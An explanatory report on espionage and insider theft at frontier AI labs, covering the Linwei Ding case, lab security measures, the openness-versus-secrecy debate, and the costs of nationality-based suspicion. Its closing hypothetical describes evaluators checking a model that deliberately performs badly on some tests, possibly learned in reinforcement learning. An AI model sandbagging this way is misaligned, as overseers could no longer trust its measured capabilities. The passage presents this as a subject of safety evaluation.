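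| Projects funded by CGTRI, the institute in MI5's alert | Alleged | Proven for a few papers | Alleged; China denies it | Alleged in general terms |
| Grant applications leaked by NIH reviewers | No, medical research | Alleged by NIH itself | Unknown | Unknown |
| Know-how from Stanford University | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown |

No case has "proven" in every column. Yeo admitted working for a foreign power, and a jury found that Ding stole AI secrets, but each case fits only in part, and the two can't be combined into one complete case. The CGTRI projects come closest to fitting all four questions, but a sponsor commissioned the research, and most of the evidence is MI5's word.

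None of these cases involved an outside collaborator taking a frontier lab's unpublished technique. It may still have happened, because a case could be in a sealed court file, a company's internal investigation, or a local news report that few people outside the country have read.

Kim's case is the only one in the table in which use of the secrets was proven. According to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*, he consulted his former employer's secrets while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty in 2022.

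### What Linwei Ding copied

Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps chips train AI models efficiently, and his job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about Google's data centres. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how, starting on 21 May 2022, he copied text from these documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged transfers from its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

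The documents described Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This is unpublished knowledge about building AI systems, but not a training technique such as late replay. A rival with these documents might run its 200 experiments faster, but it still wouldn't know which would work.

Accounts of how much he took vary. The first indictment, in March 2024, cited more than 500 files, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and the second cited more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. After the trial, prosecutors referred to more than 2,000 pages, a figure that probably covers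 only the documents they presented as containing trade secrets.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage Chinese company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and attended meetings to raise money for the company. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

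In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A document he circulated that month mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google detected a new upload in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google found the earlier uploads only around 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. He had started copying files 19 months earlier. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance on three days when he was abroad.

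### How the espionage case failed

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. A San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the espionage convictions lasted less than seven months.

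Trade secret theft doesn't require foreign involvement, but to prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. In Ding's case, their evidence for this came mostly from late 2023. He had cited China's AI policies in a presentation to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo discussed selling services to government agencies and universities.

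However, prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023. At a hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria told them it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that autumn. Prosecutors replied that he could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the beginning. Ding's lawyer argued that they could have avoided the problem by accusing him of intending to benefit China when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but they had not put the case to the jury that way.

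Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. He acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports him as saying there had been no indication at trial that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors might therefore have lost even if they had chosen different dates.

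On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge went beyond the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was.

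Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against Ding's espionage acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. Either appeal could change his row in the table.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up programme) and three linked firms. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. The decision was administrative and required no trial, and because of the word "or" it doesn't establish that Zhisuan used Google's documents. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

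It is also unclear how far Zhisuan got. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, while the indictment describes only a proposal to develop one. Neither account shows that a finished product contained Google's secrets. MiraclePlus denies investing, but according to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both could be true if the affiliate never paid, or if MiraclePlus doesn't count an affiliate's investment as its own.

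### What the Ding case shows about demand

The case shows that people would pay for this kind of knowledge. Rongshu offered Ding a senior post, and he expected investors to back a company that promised to reproduce Google's system. The published evidence doesn't show that Rongshu asked him for documents. A start-up could want an engineer with his experience for ordinary reasons, and he had begun copying before he received the emails about the job.

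Demand for AI secrets also exists outside China. The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced* describes how Anthony Levandowski took a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme. He later worked for Uber, an American competitor. The judge in his case called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen.

Both men were able to take the material because Google employed them. A visiting researcher or co-author might have learned something useful by asking Ding how the chips communicate, but could hardly have left with 14,000 pages. The case is good evidence of insider theft and commercial demand, but weak evidence about collection through conversations, peer review or joint research.

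### Is theft rare, or just hard to detect?

Google did not notice Ding's early uploads for 19 months, despite having security guards, access controls and automated monitoring. This supports the view that labs miss a lot of theft. If a company can overlook more than 1,000 uploaded files, it is even less likely to notice an engineer giving away a technique over dinner.

Edouard Harris, technology chief of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies on AI, made a much stronger claim in The Washington Times (2024). He said that what American developers were building was "just being stolen on a routine basis". The firm had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs during an investigation coordinated with the State Department. It reported poor security, such as staff working on laptops in coffee shops, and said security was much worse at smaller labs.

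Those observations are evidence that theft would be easy, but not that it happens routinely, and the article describes no particular stolen model, file or technique. Gladstone did not link the problems to specific labs because it wanted to protect its sources, so outsiders can't check its claims. The State Department said the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper.

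Gladstone also reported a second-hand account of a security official at one lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The firm was right to criticise this reasoning, since a thief does not need to release a similar model.

A sceptic can reply that Gladstone's position is hard to test. If a Chinese lookalike would suggest theft but the lack of one would not count against it, and secrecy explains the small number of public cases, it is unclear what evidence could disprove the claim. The same secrecy makes it hard to disprove the opposite claim, that theft is rare, because labs have reasons to keep quiet about their losses. A public case can alarm customers and investors, and a trial may force a company to discuss the secrets it wants to protect.

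The number of public cases is, on its own, a poor guide to the number of thefts. To use invented numbers, if there are two thefts and the labs notice one and publicise it, there will be one public case. There will also be one public case if there are 200 thefts, the labs notice ten, and only one of those ten becomes public.

Better evidence would come from labs that searched old records thoroughly, as Google did once it suspected Ding. If several labs did this and found nothing, routine copying of files would look much less likely. Defectors or seized computers could provide evidence from the collecting state's side. A search of file transfers would not detect conversations, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence against elicitation.

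The House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026 provided no evidence of AI research lost this way. The committee's announcement, *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), describes the hearing as part of a year-long review of how threats had changed since the attacks of September 2001, so AI labs were only one of its subjects. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier labs. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and other researchers in American firms.

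Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said counterintelligence had to cover a wider range of targets, especially private companies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. In Defense One's account, none of the four described a specific theft from an AI lab.

McMaster and Buchanan had held posts that gave them access to secret intelligence, and they may know of cases they can't discuss. Their experience is a reason to take the warning seriously. But they testified about China's motives and American weaknesses, which doesn't show how many techniques, if any, had leaked.

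The public evidence supports the claim that labs are attractive and vulnerable targets, but it is too thin to show whether theft is routine or rare.

### What else could explain a rival's progress?

When court cases are scarce, people sometimes treat a rival's fast progress as evidence of theft. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that is cheaper to train than expected, and its developers turn out to use late replay. The company could have got there in several ways, each of which might leave different traces in its records:

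| How the company got late replay | What its records might show |
|---|---|
| It discovered the technique independently | Many failed experiments before one that worked |
| It read a published paper with a similar idea | Notes on the paper, followed by tests of the idea |
| It hired someone who knew the technique | Few failed experiments after she joined |
| Someone gave it a hint in conversation | A sudden decision to test repeated data, with no recorded reason |
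| It copied the lab's code | Arbitrary settings that match the lab's |

Copied code can leave the clearest evidence. Suppose the lab starts late replay after 81.37% of training only because a chip failure once delayed a run. A rival that developed the technique independently would be very unlikely to choose the same number. A hint leaves much less evidence because the rival still chooses its own settings, so an investigator would find it very hard to tell whether the rival received a hint or made a good guess.

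The table omits distillation because it would not give the company the technique. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation. If that is correct, some Chinese models may have improved through improper copying without anyone leaking a training method.

Experienced people also move between companies openly. Lu Qi, who founded MiraclePlus, was a Microsoft executive before the Chinese search company Baidu recruited him in 2017 to oversee its AI work. A manager like him can use years of experience in judging which projects are worth funding without stealing any documents.

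Outsiders can't see a rival's experiment records, so they usually compare finished models. They often compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which come from Chinese companies. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap may have changed. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests and on how long companies wait before releasing their models.

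A gap of three months can be long enough for honest work. A company that can do 16 experimental runs a week would finish the 200 runs needed to find late replay in about 12 weeks. Published papers could shorten the search, and a company that began at the same time as the lab might not be behind at all. A long gap wouldn't rule out theft, since a company might have the recipe but too few chips to use it.

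Outsiders can sometimes trace a technique to a public source. DeepSeek's V3 model, whose low reported training cost surprised many people, uses a design called "mixture of experts". The model contains many small networks but saves a great deal of computing by using only a few of them for each piece of text, so only about 37 billion of its 671 billion learned numbers are active at a time.

The basic idea behind V3's mixture-of-experts design dates from 1991. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a way to use it in very large language models, and DeepSeek published its own refinements in 2024, before it released V3. Anyone could have read about this part of the design, though someone who knew only V3's training cost might have suspected that DeepSeek had stolen a secret. This history doesn't cover the rest of V3, but anyone who claims that DeepSeek stole another part would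 need to name the technique and show how the company obtained it.

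## How can a lab limit its exposure, and at what cost?

A lab that suspects a rival of learning late replay from a hint will probably never prove it. It has to protect the technique before any hint gets out, by deciding who sees it, where they see it and whom they can work for on the side. These restrictions take time and freedom from honest people, and most of the evidence for them comes from employee theft and hacking rather than from collection through contact.

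### Limiting what outsiders see

A lab can show an outsider only what bears on the question she is trying to answer. This applies to every channel that involves an agreement, including visits, fellowships, joint papers and safety testing. Someone who tests how a model responds to dangerous requests, for example, does not need to know the rule that picks documents for late replay. If the lab cuts the number of unpublished techniques an evaluator sees from 30 to three, she can pass on at most three, however long she stays.

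Somebody has to guess in advance what the task needs, and an evaluator who finds something unexpected may need a file that nobody thought to include. Researchers at Nightingale therefore feared that OpenAI's limits would keep Apollo from a definite finding. Limits on files also don't stop an engineer from explaining late replay over lunch. The public evidence for this measure is indirect. Linwei Ding's job at Google gave him authorised access to the documents he copied. His case shows how much a lab can lose through one broad account, but not how much less Google would have lost through a narrower one.

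The lab can also have the outsider read files in a supervised room, or through a remote desktop that displays a document but doesn't let her save it. This mainly protects files during placements and long evaluations. If Ding had worked through a remote desktop that blocked copying, he would have had to photograph the screen, and at ten seconds a page his 14,000 pages would have taken about 39 hours. But the same desktop would barely slow down someone who wants the core idea of late replay, because she only has to remember one sentence.

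These workspaces also make evaluation harder. Evaluators can't use their own tools unless the lab installs them, and a lab that logs every search can see what they suspect before they have finished checking. The lab could let only its security staff read the logs and withhold them from the team under examination, but the evaluators would have to trust it to do so.

### Checking sponsors and side jobs

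*Protecting Your Institution*, an August 2025 guide from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, tells universities to vet their collaborators, sponsors and funding sources. A lab can do the same by asking all outsiders to say who pays them and who else they work for. These checks are relevant to hidden sponsorship, fellowships and visiting posts.

The checks miss front organisations that nobody has identified yet and people who come under pressure after passing them. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security start-up, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what they do. His company sells software that looks for insider risks, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but Ding would have passed an identity check. The best evidence for the checks comes from the National Institutes of Health, whose cases mostly involved undisclosed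 affiliations. Those cases show that institutions can find hidden ties when they look, but not that finding them protected any research.

A lab can also require staff to get approval before they consult, or forbid paid consulting on AI. Either rule stops expert networks and fake advisory firms from hiring current employees who obey it. The engineer who took $400 an hour to discuss "trends in training efficiency" would have had to forward the offer before answering any questions. If three of her colleagues forwarded similar offers from three different firms, the lab might notice that one client was using all of them to gather parts of the same research.

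The rule doesn't cover former employees, or current employees who give the same answers for free at a conference. Universities would find a ban harder to adopt, because consulting is a normal way for professors' research to reach companies, but they could insist on knowing the client's name. There appear to be no published figures on how many approaches such rules have stopped.

### Reporting odd contacts

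Early in 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown and shared his interest in climbing. He turned down a dinner invitation, met her again the next day near his hotel, and told Google's security team about her. The team later said she was very probably a spy. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* summarises the New York Times investigation that reported the story.

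Reporting can help with any channel, including approaches that no contract covers, but only if the target notices something suspicious. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trains its staff to notice these approaches sooner. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and makes small talk about work. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards after use. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about spies.

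A member of Google's security team told the New York Times that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses romance to get information, had nearly doubled in a year. Better training may explain part of that increase, and part of the rise of about 7% in the American defence count of illicit attempts, to roughly 2,900 in fiscal year 2025. The gym case appears to be one success, but there is no way to know how many similar conversations went unreported.

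People will also report less if they expect punishment for having talked. A company can easily go from monitoring conduct to monitoring categories of people. Some companies discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences, which would penalise a large group for something very few of them would do.

### Delaying papers

Suppose the lab holds back its paper on late replay for six months. If a rival starts looking for the technique at the same time and finds it in about 12 weeks, as in the earlier example, the delay gains the lab 12 weeks against that rival, not 26. For the other 14 weeks, the delay keeps the technique only from people who were not looking as hard, such as a university group that might have found a mistake in it.

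Delaying publication protects a result from people who would read the paper, but it shortens the time that peer reviewers have the paper before the public does only if the lab also delays submission or posts a preprint first. Delay also makes private contact more valuable to a collector, because a careless remark about an unpublished idea can save him most of the work of finding it. Once the paper is out, he gains little by asking its author for the core idea. A lab that publishes less therefore has to be more careful about what its researchers say in private.

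In April 2025, the press reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers. There appears to be no public confirmation that it still applies. *Shifting Tides*, a summary of those reports on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, says DeepMind replied that the new process told researchers early on what they could publish, and that it still produced hundreds of papers a year. Nobody has published evidence that the embargo kept a technique from a competitor.

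### Dividing the lab from the inside

A lab can reduce its exposure most by limiting what its own employees see, because they know far more than outside researchers do. In the hypothetical lab whose 1,000 researchers each know 50 unpublished techniques, cutting that number to ten would eliminate 40,000 instances of a researcher knowing one. Sending away all five embedded evaluators would eliminate 150. Compartmentalizing research helps against elicitation, consulting and conference talk, because people can't reveal techniques they never learned.

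Internal access restrictions are also expensive, because they hide failed experiments from the lab's own teams as well as from rivals, and teams may repeat them. If five teams look for a technique like late replay and can't see one another's failures, they could use 1,000 runs between them on a search that needs 200.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

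Compartments can fail where people from several of them meet, and walls and turnstiles may not stop an insider from recording what is said there. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The criminal complaint, described in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, alleges that people used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, but prosecutors said they had no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer noted that the charge concerns illegal recording, not theft of secrets.

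### What the companies say they do

Companies describe their security only in general terms, and more specific claims usually come from unnamed sources.

| Company | What it has said | What news reports add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its security team has experience in physical security, insider risk and information security; it agrees a scope with embedded assessors | Training about elicitation; walled-off areas; recruitment from the CIA |
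| Anthropic | It uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring; it withholds model architecture from embedded evaluators by default | Recruitment from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles |
| Google DeepMind | In 2025, that it still published hundreds of papers a year | Warnings to Google staff about spies; a 2025 embargo whose current status is unclear |

In the filing before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic also told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Companies list many hypothetical risks in such filings, but this sentence describes something that has already happened.

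AI companies are hiring more counterintelligence staff, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies evidently take the threat seriously, but their spending isn't evidence that the protection works.

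### The case for closing further

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, set out the tension in testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. In Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, lab employees travel, change jobs and publish, and this openness both drives innovation and gives spies a "massive attack surface". Someone who wants labs to close further needs four premises:

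1. **Unpublished methods give a useful lead.** This is probably true of some methods, though the lead can be short.
2. **States seek those methods through contact.** The official warnings and the gym incident make this likely, although the public account doesn't say who sent the woman or what she wanted to learn.
3. **They succeed often enough to matter.** No public case shows this for a frontier lab, but secrecy could be hiding some.
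4. **Closing further would prevent more harm than it causes.** This depends entirely on what the lab closes. A rule against unapproved consulting costs little, while shutting out safety evaluators would leave almost all of the exposure in place.

In reply to the doubt about the third premise, a supporter of closure can argue that a lab can't wait for proof, because it can't make late replay secret again once a rival has it. This is a good argument for precautions with few drawbacks, but a weaker one for precautions with serious drawbacks, because a lab can't undo the release of a dangerous model either.

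### The case for openness

Outsiders find problems that developers have missed, and this is the best-supported premise in the case for giving them access. METR, Redwood and American government testers all found such vulnerabilities using access that the public does not have.

Publication brings in many more readers. Suppose a paper on late replay contains a serious mistake, and each outside reader has a 1 in 500 chance of spotting it. With 2,000 readers, the chance that at least one spots it is about 98%. Five evaluators reading the same paper would have only a 1% chance. But if they can also open the code and rerun the experiments, each might have a 1 in 5 chance, which raises the group's chance to 67%. These numbers are invented, but a lab has to estimate the real ones when it replaces many readers with a few well-informed ones.

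A lab that restricts its research also chooses the few people who see it. Sherwood News reported in 2025 that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Secrecy kept OpenAI from seeing criticism it might have used to fix them.

Restricting publication can also make recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations on papers. Some DeepMind staff told reporters in 2025 that they were frustrated by the company's restrictions on publishing. It is unknown how many left because of them, and a lab that pays very well may still attract researchers who would prefer to publish.

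Shared progress has a longer record as a reason to publish, including the published ideas that led to the transformer and DeepSeek's V3. However, a single lab can read everyone else's papers and publish none of its own, so shared progress is a strong reason for the field to stay open but a weak one for any particular company to open up first.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a lab can keep the benefits of access without open publication by showing its work to evaluators under an agreement. This largely answers the point about safety testing, as METR's arrangement at Anthropic suggests, because evaluators can publish their findings without revealing the lab's methods. It partly answers the point about errors, but it does not help a university group that could have built on late replay or a researcher who wants credit for it.

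Much also depends on whether the agreement protects techniques or the company's reputation. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a lifetime ban on criticising Google in some British DeepMind contracts. Staff said it could stop them from warning the public about AI risks. In October 2026 a Google executive told them the company wouldn't enforce it against staff who leave, and Google has since dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but existing contracts remain unchanged. British law already voids terms that prevent protected whistleblowing. A promise not to criticise an employer does nothing to keep late replay from a rival, so a lab could give up such clauses without weakening security.

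### What suspicion by nationality costs

Mint reports that some Trump administration officials regard Chinese nationals working at AI companies as a security vulnerability. The United States has already tried a security programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018. It was meant to prosecute trade secret theft, economic espionage and covert influence, and it also covered researchers who hid Chinese ties.

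The government had reasons for the China Initiative. The Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. The Initiative also led to convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain aircraft engine technology by inviting American experts to give talks in China. But the percentages partly reflect where investigators looked, and they measure the share of cases connected with China, not the share of Chinese scientists who steal anything.

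Several cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury could not reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. The charges in all three cases concerned disclosure and related fraud, not passing secrets to China. In late 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial.

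The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one label had helped create a harmful perception that they had.

Researchers have tried to measure the effects in different ways:

| Study | Design | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), *Caught in the Crossfire* | Survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts, from December 2021 to March 2022; publication records to trace moves | 72% did not feel safe as researchers; 61% had thought about leaving the country; 45% of those who had held federal grants would avoid applying |
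| Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024), on the NIH investigations | Publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those with Chinese collaborators to those with collaborators elsewhere | Productivity fell among those with Chinese collaborators, especially after weighting papers by impact |
| Robert Flynn and colleagues (2024), *Building a Wall Around Science* | CVs and publications, comparing changes among ethnically Chinese and other researchers | From 2016 to 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctorate; productivity of those working in the country fell by 2–6% |

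The survey is the easiest of the three to read too much into. People who were worried had more reason to answer it, and considering leaving is a much smaller step than leaving. The same paper reports that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, but the rise began well before the Initiative, and better jobs in China could explain part of it. The other two studies have comparison groups, so they are stronger evidence that something specific to China had an effect. Neither can cleanly separate the Initiative's effects from those of the NIH investigations, visa rules and general hostility between the two countries.

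For an AI lab, losing recruits is probably the largest of these harms, since China trains so many of the field's best researchers. The lab also loses the techniques those researchers would have developed there, perhaps to a competitor. Suspicion may also discourage reporting, because an engineer with a Chinese passport who receives a strange message can't be sure whether telling security will protect her or make her a suspect.

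Checks on conduct and funding apply equally to everyone. Charles Lieber, whom prosecutors pursued under the Initiative, is an American, so he would have passed a check on origin. He lied about his outside appointment, which a check on affiliations covers. Screening by nationality also flags thousands of honest applicants along with a handful who are directed by a state, as the earlier calculation of false alarms showed.

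The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* rejects blanket bans on foreign researchers and proposes that AI systems vet them instead, partly by analysing their voices. It gives no error rates. A system trained on past prosecutions, in which nearly all the defendants belong to one ethnic group, could also in effect screen people by origin. Feith's list of privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and anomalous activity is more useful, because a lab can apply every item without asking where someone was born.

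### What governments offer labs

A private company doesn't have an intelligence agency's information, so a lab may have no way to learn that a consultancy is a front, while the agency may have known for months. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government should treat lab security as its own responsibility rather than as a private business decision.

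The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) took a step in that direction in June. It gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help to vet staff, run joint exercises and give technical support of the kind defence contractors receive. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the scheme is voluntary. Help with vetting could be very useful, but a lab that rejects someone on secret advice can't tell her why, so she can't correct a mistake in it.

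The same memorandum orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American interests. A Chinese lab could reasonably adopt most of the measures described here for the same reasons.

In July Defense One reported that the White House had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI. By contrast, recent orders on quantum computing had given the FBI and intelligence agencies specific tasks in protecting that research. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Its chair, Jay Clayton, called commercial and state espionage "realities". But none of the announced committees is specifically about counterintelligence, and Feldman and his co-authors were still calling for a government role at the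 end of November. The June memorandum also promised a classified annex, so there could be a framework that isn't public.

The administration has also dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Biden administration created to fight technology theft and export violations. The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. In response to critics, the White House cites a 42% rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025, according to Key4biz. That figure includes all counterintelligence arrests and doesn't show how many involved AI.

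Feith wants a lasting agreement in which the government gives labs classified warnings and investigative help, and labs meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response. He would offer start-ups a lighter version, with a named official to call. That would suit a small company that discovers something like late replay but has no former intelligence officers on staff.

Government help can add to a lab's exposure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a voluntary scheme in which companies give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. The framework is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the testers see or how the government protects it.

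### A safety team asks for an unreleased model

Suppose four researchers from a nonprofit ask the lab that discovered late replay for eight weeks of access to its next model. They want to know whether the model deliberately does badly on some tests and whether reinforcement learning taught it to. The lab reviews their request item by item.

| Requested item | How it helps | What it could reveal | Decision |
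|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | They can't test anything without it | How the model behaves | Yes |
| Its hidden reasoning | It may show the model planning to do badly | With enough text, a rival could train on it | Yes, on the lab's computers, with no downloads |
| Four checkpoints from reinforcement learning | They show when the behaviour appeared | Something about what the lab rewards | Yes |
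| Five checkpoints from earlier training | They help only if the behaviour began before reinforcement learning | The jump that gives away late replay | Not yet |
| The full training code | It adds little for this question | The whole recipe | No; an engineer answers written questions |

The hard part is deciding whether to give access to the two sets of checkpoints. The lab estimates that releasing a model with this flaw would mean a loss of 1,000 units. It thinks access to the checkpoints from reinforcement learning would raise the chance of catching such a flaw before release by one percentage point, which is worth ten units. The lab would lose 50 units if a rival got its reward method, so giving access is worthwhile unless the chance of a leak exceeds 20%. If one evaluator in 1,000 would pass something on, the chance for a team of four is about 0.4%, and the lab would still be right to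 agree if the real risk were fifty times higher.

The earlier checkpoints would raise the chance of catching a flaw by only 0.05 points. The lab values that gain at half a unit and the loss of late replay at 500, so access is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 0.1%. The lab's estimate is above that. All these numbers are guesses, but writing them down shows the lab which one it needs to get right.

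Then the lab asks all four people who has paid them in the past three years and what other work they do. One, a Chinese citizen, discloses that she held a state scholarship as a student. Her obligations to the funder have ended, and the lab approves her after its lawyers check the export rules, as they do for any foreign visitor. Another, an American, consults through an expert network for a client he can't name. The lab asks him to stop until the project is over, and he agrees.

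The contract lets the team publish its conclusions. The lab can remove details of its techniques but not unwelcome findings, and the team can say publicly when it disagrees with a cut. The four team members also agree to report any unusual contact, and the lab promises not to hold an honest report against them.

In the fifth week, the researchers find that the model was already doing badly on purpose in the first checkpoint from reinforcement learning. They need to know whether the behaviour was there before that stage began, so the lab reconsiders whether to share the five earlier checkpoints and gives them only the last one. That checkpoint is enough to answer the question, and without the other four to compare it with, the researchers can't see the jump between checkpoints.
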